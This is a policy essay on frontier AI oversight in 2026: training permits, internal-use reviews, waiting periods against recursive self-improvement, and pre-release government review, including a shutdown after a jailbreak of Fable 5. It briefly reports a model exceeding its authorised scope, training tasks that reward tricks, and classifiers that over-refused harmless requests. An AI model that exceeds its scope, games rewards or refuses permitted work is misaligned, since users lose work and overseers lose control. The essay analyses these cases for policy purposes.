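A poor forecast of a model's abilities does less damage if permission to train doesn't depend on its accuracy. Before training, reviewers can inspect the locks, networks and staff access without knowing what the model will be able to do. The company can build containment for a more capable model than it expects, and agree to stop training if a snapshot exceeds the forecast. A large forecasting error then leads to a review, provided the snapshot is tested before the model does any harm. These measures don't fix a rule that requires officials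 to certify in advance that a model will never have a certain ability. The risk of a wrong forecast is a good reason to limit the first permission to starting the run and to require another before the model gets powerful tools.

Some training runs also have no clear beginning. Companies keep training existing models, and they use older models to write training data and to score newer ones. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, it hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. A rule that applies to "new models" would lead to disputes about which models count as new.

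OpenAI avoids some of that argument by asking for documents both before a run starts and before it continues. A regulator could go further and permit a fixed amount of compute for training from a named snapshot, whatever the company calls the work. It would have to count small updates together, because ten updates that each use 5 per cent of the original training compute add up to half of it. Faults that pass from one model to the next need a different remedy. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that OpenAI wants its training process to make it easy to identify everything a misaligned model was used for, including data generation and scoring, so that engineers can undo the effects. That is feasible inside one company, but much harder when a developer trains on text from someone else's model.

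The worry about secrets grows with the amount of detail disclosed. A notice that gives the date, size and location of a run reveals little about how the company trains its models. The chip challenges that Belfield describes reveal only whether a chip is in use. A full safety case is far more sensitive because it describes the training methods and the weakest points in the defences. A rival or a foreign intelligence service would learn much from a leaked copy.

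Reviewers could read the sensitive parts on the company's premises and give the regulator only their conclusions and the conditions for stopping. This would protect the details but make the regulator dependent on the reviewers. Disclosure also has benefits. METR and Redwood could find weaknesses in OpenAI's systems only because OpenAI let them look. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the flaw. Belfield expects companies to need help from their governments' security agencies to resist foreign states, so some officials would learn about the defences even without a licensing regime.

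Belfield also argues that review would add little work, since only a few companies carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year, and they already plan those runs carefully. This is probably true of the paperwork, but OpenAI's experience suggests that the safeguards cost more. Meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused what Help Net Security described as significant costs and delays to frontier research. A company that had skipped those safeguards would find a serious review expensive, and would have a strong reason to want the rule to require only notice.

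## Review before a model is used inside the company or helps build the next one

Staff can start using a new model the day its training run ends. They may use it on the company's own code and experiments for months before any customer sees it, so a review at public release comes too late to cover that work.

The best evidence of this gap comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff worked inside the company for 11 weeks. They learned of three models, then unreleased, that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An earlier company document had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a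 la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models, so anyone who studied only the released ones would have underestimated the pace.

Some models may not be released for a long time. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that by 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them. In the meantime, a model used inside the company may have more access than any customer would give it, including access to the code and servers that will be used to build its successor.

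### Internal use in current law

California's SB 53 covers internal use, but mostly through documents the company writes. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

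The law doesn't require the company to wait for a reply. The company's fuller report on each new model is due only on deployment, which the law defines as making the model available to third parties. Anthropic finished training three models in about four months, so a quarterly summary could arrive after staff had moved on to a newer model.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's. All three rely on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence that officials can check. Ziosi and colleagues support this approach but list self-improving AI among the problems California has yet to address.

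The EU's Code of Practice requires a full risk report when a model is released to the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the AI Office may learn of that use only after it has happened. A company could make its research staff's first use of the model a trigger point for the code's lighter tests, but it doesn't have to.

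Another weakness of rules based on company documents is that a regulator who reads only the document written for compliance may miss the one that guides the company's decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi gives the example of Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy.

### Amodei's outline of November 2026

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes legislation that would extend review to internal use. He calls it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so it has no legal force and no bill text. It follows his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

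The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out the five principles:

| Principle | What the law would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it, and disclosure of serious incidents |
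| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, covering biology, hacking, loss of control and national security, with power to block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent assessors with access close to an employee's |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future frontier models |
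| Pacing the frontier | A block on training or deploying models that pass set levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security |

Amodei prefers the capability thresholds in the fifth principle to caps on computing power. He doesn't propose specific thresholds and would let a qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI models, set them. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed the rules.

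The first two principles would make the start of internal use a checkpoint. A company would have to assess a model before its own engineers relied on it, and officials could stop them from using it. The fourth would delay one kind of internal use even if the model had passed its tests.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has promised to make the new principles one of his top priorities, and a bill containing them would make that promise easy to test.

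OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each new threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Diario TI notes that their plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role.

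### The wait and Anthropic's 14-day version

The proposed wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, so researchers could use the new model during the wait to look for security flaws or improve monitoring.

Anthropic has begun a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei has said the period may get longer, and he thinks even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

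Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary rule. Embedded evaluators could check the records of who used the model and for what, but they would need a definition of safety research to check those records against.

### How much a wait slows progress

The effect depends on how long each generation of models takes to build. If a generation takes T days and multiplies ability by g, a wait of w days gives a yearly gain, G, of:

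G = g^(365 / (T + w))

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models takes 120 days and is 1.5 times as capable as the last. With no wait between generations, models would become 1.5^(365/120), or about 3.4, times as capable in a year. Adding Anthropic's 14-day wait to each generation would reduce that to 3.0, a 60-day wait to 2.3 and a 90-day wait to 2.0.

This assumes that all work on the next generation stops during the wait. In practice, the company can collect data, prepare its data centre and finish safety tests without the new model. If it does 30 days of necessary work during a 90-day wait, the wait delays the next generation by only 60 days. The table shows the yearly gain for different amounts of overlap:

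| Wait | No overlap | 30 days of overlap | 60 days of overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4 times | 3.4 times | 3.4 times |
| 14 days | 3.0 times | 3.4 times | 3.4 times |
| 60 days | 2.3 times | 2.7 times | 3.4 times |
| 90 days | 2.0 times | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |

The 14-day rule would not delay a company that already spends two weeks testing a new model before giving it to researchers. With 60 days of overlap, the shorter of Amodei's proposed waits would not slow it either. The rule would still give the company's human researchers time with the model, which is its stated purpose, but it would do little to limit the pace.

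The researchers can also keep working with an older model during the wait. If they work at three-quarters of full speed, a 90-day wait delays them by 22.5 days, and the yearly gain is 2.8 times. If AI did nearly all the research, and the older model worked at a tenth of the new one's speed, the same wait would delay progress by 81 days, and the yearly gain would be 2.1 times. The rule therefore has little effect while AI only assists researchers, but a large effect when each model depends on the last.

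A wait matters most if AI makes each generation much faster to build. If a model could build its successor in almost no time, a 90-day wait would still limit the company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. With a gain of 1.5 times per generation, those limits allow yearly gains of about 5 and 12 times. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations and a gain of nearly 40,000 times. The gain per generation is unlikely to stay constant, so that last figure is not a forecast, but it shows how little protection two weeks would give against full recursive self-improvement.

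The wait limits only the number of model generations. A company might respond by building fewer models with larger improvements, which could be harder to test than a series of small steps. It might also make many small updates, each too minor to trigger the wait. The regulator would have to count these together, as with permission to train, by comparing each update with the last model that completed its wait.

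### Measuring how much research AI does

An agency with the power to lengthen the wait would need to know how much AI was already speeding up research. Anthropic published one possible measure in September 2026, an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

The rise is too large to ignore, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A newer model may rate the same work differently, and a company subject to the rule would have reason to prefer low ratings. The share is also a weak measure of how important the work is. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still make every important decision, development may not be much faster. A regulator could have people rate a random sample of the same projects and publish how much their ratings differ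 from the models' ratings.

Another measure is the pace of improvement. Anthropic reported publicly in August that it had seen no sustained doubling, and that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

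METR's own November estimate of 1.9 times has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

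Anthropic's August statement may still have been true given these numbers, but a threshold at a factor of 2 would currently give no clear answer, because the interval includes values above and below 2. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If a legal duty depended on that threshold, the law would have to specify whether the duty applies when the evidence is unclear.

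Staff surveys are poor evidence of how much a model speeds up a company's work. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because individual gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

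Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, since publishing ways to speed up development would defeat the purpose of a speed limit, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from an agency that has to decide how long the wait should be.

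The wait also needs a test for which models are "significantly" more capable. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common scale. Perplexity is easy to calculate and companies could compare it across models, but later training can make a model a better researcher without making it better at predicting text. Testing research skill would measure the danger more directly. OpenAI already assigns its models a level for self-improvement and has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

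### What counts as self-improvement

A ban on recursive self-improvement would need an enforceable definition, and Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone has one. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, distinguishes a single limited improvement from an improvement to the process that produces further improvements. He gives two cases that are hard to classify: a coding agent that improves the software that trains models, and an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results.

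The problem is practical because AI assistance is now routine. Anthropic said in June that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges. A ban on self-improvement that covered every contribution by a model would stop most of that programming. If the ban covered only self-improvement with no human involved, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step without understanding it.

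The absence of a human is also a poor test of whether a model is improving itself. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits in a closed loop. An automated program judged each design, and the model tried again without human input between rounds. The loop produced circuits rather than a better model. Applying the same loop to the software that trains Claude would be much closer to self-improvement.

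In a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data, which AI models have done for years, to a model building its successor, which then builds another, all without human intervention or understanding. The waiting period avoids the need to decide where on this spectrum a company is, because it keeps a particular model from one kind of work for a set time.

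The exemption for safety research is then hard to define, because some research improves both safety and capability. For example, a model might find and repair flawed training tasks that let its successor earn high scores through tricks. The successor would be more honest, and probably also better at the tasks. A strict exemption would forbid this work during the wait, while a loose one would allow much of the research that the wait is meant to delay.

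A rule could instead restrict where the results go. The company could use the new model to test security, search for misbehaviour and study existing systems, but could not put the resulting code, data or scores into the next training run until the wait was over. Evaluators could check this from the training records more easily than they could judge a researcher's intentions. The rule would delay some safety improvements, so the agency might need to allow exceptions for urgent ones.

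Lorica prefers requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors, though he isn't sure a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in research. Customers don't give a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems, so public use may not reveal the risks of granting that access. He considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

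### Too short, or a gift to rivals

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, called Amodei's proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic partly supports him. In the illustration, ability now grows 3.4-fold a year without a wait. With a 90-day wait, it could still grow about fivefold a year if building a generation took almost no time. To guarantee that the pace didn't rise, the wait would have to be 120 days, as long as a generation takes now. But Yoon's criticism is too broad, because an agency could extend the wait, and the thresholds in the fifth principle could stop a model altogether. Nobody can know whether the thresholds would do so until someone proposes values for them.

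Häggström objects most strongly to the 14-day version. If six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from a loss of control, the rule would delay that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same calculation, a 90-day wait would delay it by 540 days, or about a year and a half. Häggström would rather the company stopped altogether, whatever its rivals did, and criticises Amodei for putting off the longer wait until others must adopt it too. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, and would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

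Other critics think the wait would mainly help competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post, collects the complaints that Anthropic wants the law to hold back its American rivals while it catches up and that Chinese developers would ignore the rule. A wait that applies to every American company should leave their ranking mostly unchanged. But Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and a law with the same wording would make the leader wait while a company just behind it kept going.

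The complaint about China is more serious. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a Chinese developer improves its models 3.4-fold a year, while a 90-day wait with no overlap holds the Americans to 2.0-fold. The Chinese developer would catch up in about 14 months if it started six months behind, and in about 28 if it started a year behind. If the wait slowed American research by only a quarter while it lasted, closing even the six-month gap would take more than three years, but the wait would also do much less to slow the Americans. The calculation probably overstates how fast the Chinese developer would catch up, because a developer that learns from the leaders' published methods and models will have less to copy when the leaders slow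 down.

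## Review before public release

Waiting periods for internal use are still mostly proposals and company experiments, but US officials have intervened in public releases. In the summer of 2026, they forced one company to take its newest models offline and persuaded another to limit a launch. At the time, Congress had passed no law on reviewing AI models, and President Trump had just signed an order that ruled out compulsory licences.

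### A voluntary order with a classified threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process, including a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model it was building met that definition. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could help officials choose those partners. The partners would get early access so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

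The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the policy analyst Neil Chilson notes that officials also have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for advising on who may receive it. A company could therefore wait much longer than 30 days even if everyone followed the order.

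A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off signing that draft because he thought it might be too burdensome. The shorter period was the main change in the version he signed. Dean Ball, who had earlier argued for regulating AI companies instead of models, called the change a very small concession. He also objected to the classified threshold, because most staff at AI companies have no security clearance and wouldn't know whether the model they were training was covered. Ball doubted that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer. They could probably find a dangerous ability in that time, since Anthropic once planned to finish its own tests in about a month, but fixing the problem could take longer.

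The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a scheme without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Another clause, common in executive orders, denies companies any right enforceable in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days would have no claim under the order.

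### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, wherever they lived. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

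Accounts of the shutdown give its length as either 18 or 19 days, and the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explain the difference. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, with the government's approval.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But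 Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and outsiders heard only one side of the technical argument because the government never published its evidence.

The two sides also disagreed about what led to the order. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. A report of a bypass still led to a shutdown within three days, so rules for what happens after release are needed even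 when the review before it is thorough.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before.

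Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he also announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Government approval before the public may use a model is very close to a licence, regardless of what the order of 2 June called it.

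### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had complied but objected to making this kind of government access "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

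No order forced OpenAI to limit the launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published earlier, on the day of the preview, similarly called the voluntary programme a de facto system of involuntary licensing. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its government contracts, but it had just seen a rival lose its best product for two weeks, and that probably played some part.

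The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August, an official confirmed that it was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report based on three anonymous sources. They described a review that covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. The models run in secure environments, and the companies' employees face limits on using them during the 30 days. If this second-hand account is accurate, the framework also delays some internal use, a restriction that is not in the order.

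Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right called in September for the framework to be published. Stan also noted that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, so the biggest companies knew rules that their smaller competitors could not read. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still not public, and it appears to have remained unpublished as of early December.

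On 3 December, officials met six companies to discuss a separate agreement, the White House accord on AI that the companies had signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. These steps concern the companies' internal controls, not how the government reviews a model.

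The White House doesn't appear to have given a public reason for keeping the framework secret. The order requires classification only for the benchmarking process. There are good reasons for that, since a company that knew the test tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. These are much weaker reasons to hide how long a review can last or how a company can challenge the result. When Trump signed the order, Ball bet that officials had classified the benchmark to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10²⁶ FLOP. He gave no evidence for this, and the secrecy makes it impossible to check.

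### Five questions about procedure

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. Her complaint is that nobody can tell whether this review follows rules or depends on a company's relationship with the White House. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer:

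| Question | The position in summer 2026 | What De Mooy proposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes a model covered? | A classified benchmark and a decision by the NSA's director | Public categories of dangerous ability, a public standard of evidence and a public decision process |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days, with no clear start, grounds for extension or consequence | A maximum period, followed by release unless the government names a legal power to continue |
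| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations, with no published criteria | Clear responsibility for the choice, and published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Private negotiation | Written reasons, a stated way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority |
| What does the public learn, and when? | Very little | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction |

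Every review would end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The government would have to explain each decision in writing. De Mooy answers the argument for secrecy with the example of US export rules, which for decades published the key lengths at which encryption software needed government attention. The government kept its assessment methods classified, but companies could still work out their obligations from the published key lengths.

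AI has no measure as convenient as encryption key length. De Mooy would use a compute threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities. The government could at least publish which hacking abilities lead to review, such as taking over a network without human help, while keeping the test networks secret.

The Atlantic Council proposes adding a threshold to separate bugs that a company can simply repair from national emergencies. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could help set this threshold. It would score a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first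 point because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would give companies and officials a common vocabulary, but officials should not leave the scoring to companies with a stake in the result. Someone would also still have to decide which score justifies a shutdown.

Of these reforms, written reasons would probably have helped most in the June shutdown, because Anthropic could have started work on the right problem at once and outside experts could have checked the government's claim. The Atlantic Council wants the government to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before any emergency order and send a copy to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. It also proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence, but that limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days. An appeal might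 not have helped either, because it could have taken longer than the negotiations.

An official may not have time to document a dangerous jailbreak carefully before acting. If the jailbreak let anyone attack hospitals, for example, waiting even a day could be a mistake. The law could allow an immediate order based on a one-page finding and require fuller evidence within two days. The government could then act quickly without leaving the company to wait weeks for an explanation.

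### The American AI Security Act and Third Way's plan

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would create such a power. Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September 2026, and the two introduced it on 10 November. It is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

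The Commerce Department would write the rules for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes these as the most powerful models, and the department's rules would largely determine which ones qualify. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

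The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, so they would act much like requirements. If the NSA recommended a safeguard that nobody knew how to build, it would effectively veto deployment. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

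An understaffed agency could therefore let a dangerous model through. If five companies each submit a new or substantially modified model every two months, the NSA would receive 30 submissions a year. With 30-day reviews, it would have an average of 2.5 under way at any time, or about five if every review needs the extension. Companies often release models close together to keep up with one another, so the number under way would sometimes exceed these averages.

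A company could also use up the review period by sending information late, so the 30 days should begin only when the submission is complete, and the NSA should have to say within a few days whether anything is missing. If the agency had found something alarming but not finished its review by day 60, officials could still use emergency powers, as they did in June. They would have to use those powers rarely, or companies would stop trusting the deadline.

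Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposed mandatory review in August. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) proposes having a reviewer decide directly whether each frontier model is safe to release and withholding those that fail from the public. He considers two reviewers: the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and private verifiers licensed by the government.

| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act | Third Way's proposal |
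| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Signed 2 June 2026 | Introduced 10 November 2026 | Memo of 20 August 2026 |
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reviewer | NSA and other agencies | NSA | CAISI or private verifiers |
| Dangers reviewed | Hacking | Hacking and three kinds of weapon | Any catastrophic harm |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | A limit, with no figure |
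| If time runs out | Not specified | The company may deploy | Not specified |

Sexton's plan is broader and would probably catch more. But judging whether a model is safe to release is much harder than judging whether it can help someone build a particular weapon, and passing tests is weak evidence that a model is safe in general. Sexton concedes that a finding of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants testing to continue after release. The NSA's narrower task is easier to finish in 30 days, though it leaves out models that act dangerously on their own.

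Money would be a problem for either plan. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million a year. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA has the clearances but is used to working in secret. A mandatory review there could repeat the faults of the voluntary one unless the law requires the agency to publish its reasons and results. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no such requirement.

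### Releasing a model in stages

A reviewer with doubts about a model has options between blocking it and releasing it to everyone. The company can limit who uses the model or what it will do, and relax those limits as evidence comes in. Sexton would give defenders of critical infrastructure first access to every frontier model.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners and to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. This head start is useful only if they finish the repairs before attackers get a model of similar ability. The organisations with the most old software and the fewest engineers, such as small hospitals, may need more time than a short preview allows.

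When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it gave the public the model's general abilities but used classifiers to block hacking requests. It set the classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, someone who found a small gap in the filter would usually reach only harmless material. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

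Withholding functions lets far more people benefit from a model than limiting access to a short list of users does, but it relies on the filter. Anyone who gets around the filter gains the dangerous ability, and Anthropic doubts that any company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A user list is harder to get around because an attacker has to steal an account or fool the company about who they are.

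The first stage can also produce evidence for the next. Suppose a model causes a serious failure once in 100,000 sessions. If 100 partners run 100 sessions each, they have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. With 3,000 sessions each, their chance rises to 95 per cent. A public launch with a million sessions a day would produce about ten failures every day. A stage should therefore last until the partners have run enough sessions to be likely to see such failures, rather than end on a fixed date. Even a long preview is a poor test of deliberate misuse, because trusted partners don't usually try to break the safeguards.

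OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes went beyond its authorised scope. Limiting the release to trusted users would not have dealt with this problem, because that protects against customers with bad intentions, and here the danger came from the model itself. The most trusted customers also run the hospitals, banks and power grids where an agent that exceeds its instructions could do the most damage. Blocking hacking requests would not have been enough either, because the model might take a step that no user had requested.

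The cancellation also shows a gap in the federal plans. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, and the American AI Security Act would add tests of weapons-related abilities. A model could score below the danger level on both and still ignore the limits its user sets. A reviewer who tested only for those abilities might have cleared GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found the problem by testing for something else. The NSA's testers should therefore also give models long tasks with clear boundaries and record whether the models cross them.

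Staged release also gives power to whoever draws up the list. De Mooy warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to one political party before an election and withholding it from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but with no published criteria, it would be hard to detect.

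Another risk is that the first stage never ends. When the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its wider group of American and foreign partners. A company and its reviewer could avoid an open-ended preview by agreeing in advance on conditions for wider access, such as completing a set number of sessions without a serious failure, fixing every serious bypass, and giving infrastructure operators time to install their patches. If those conditions were met and the government still objected, it would have to give a new reason.

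### Open weights and later updates

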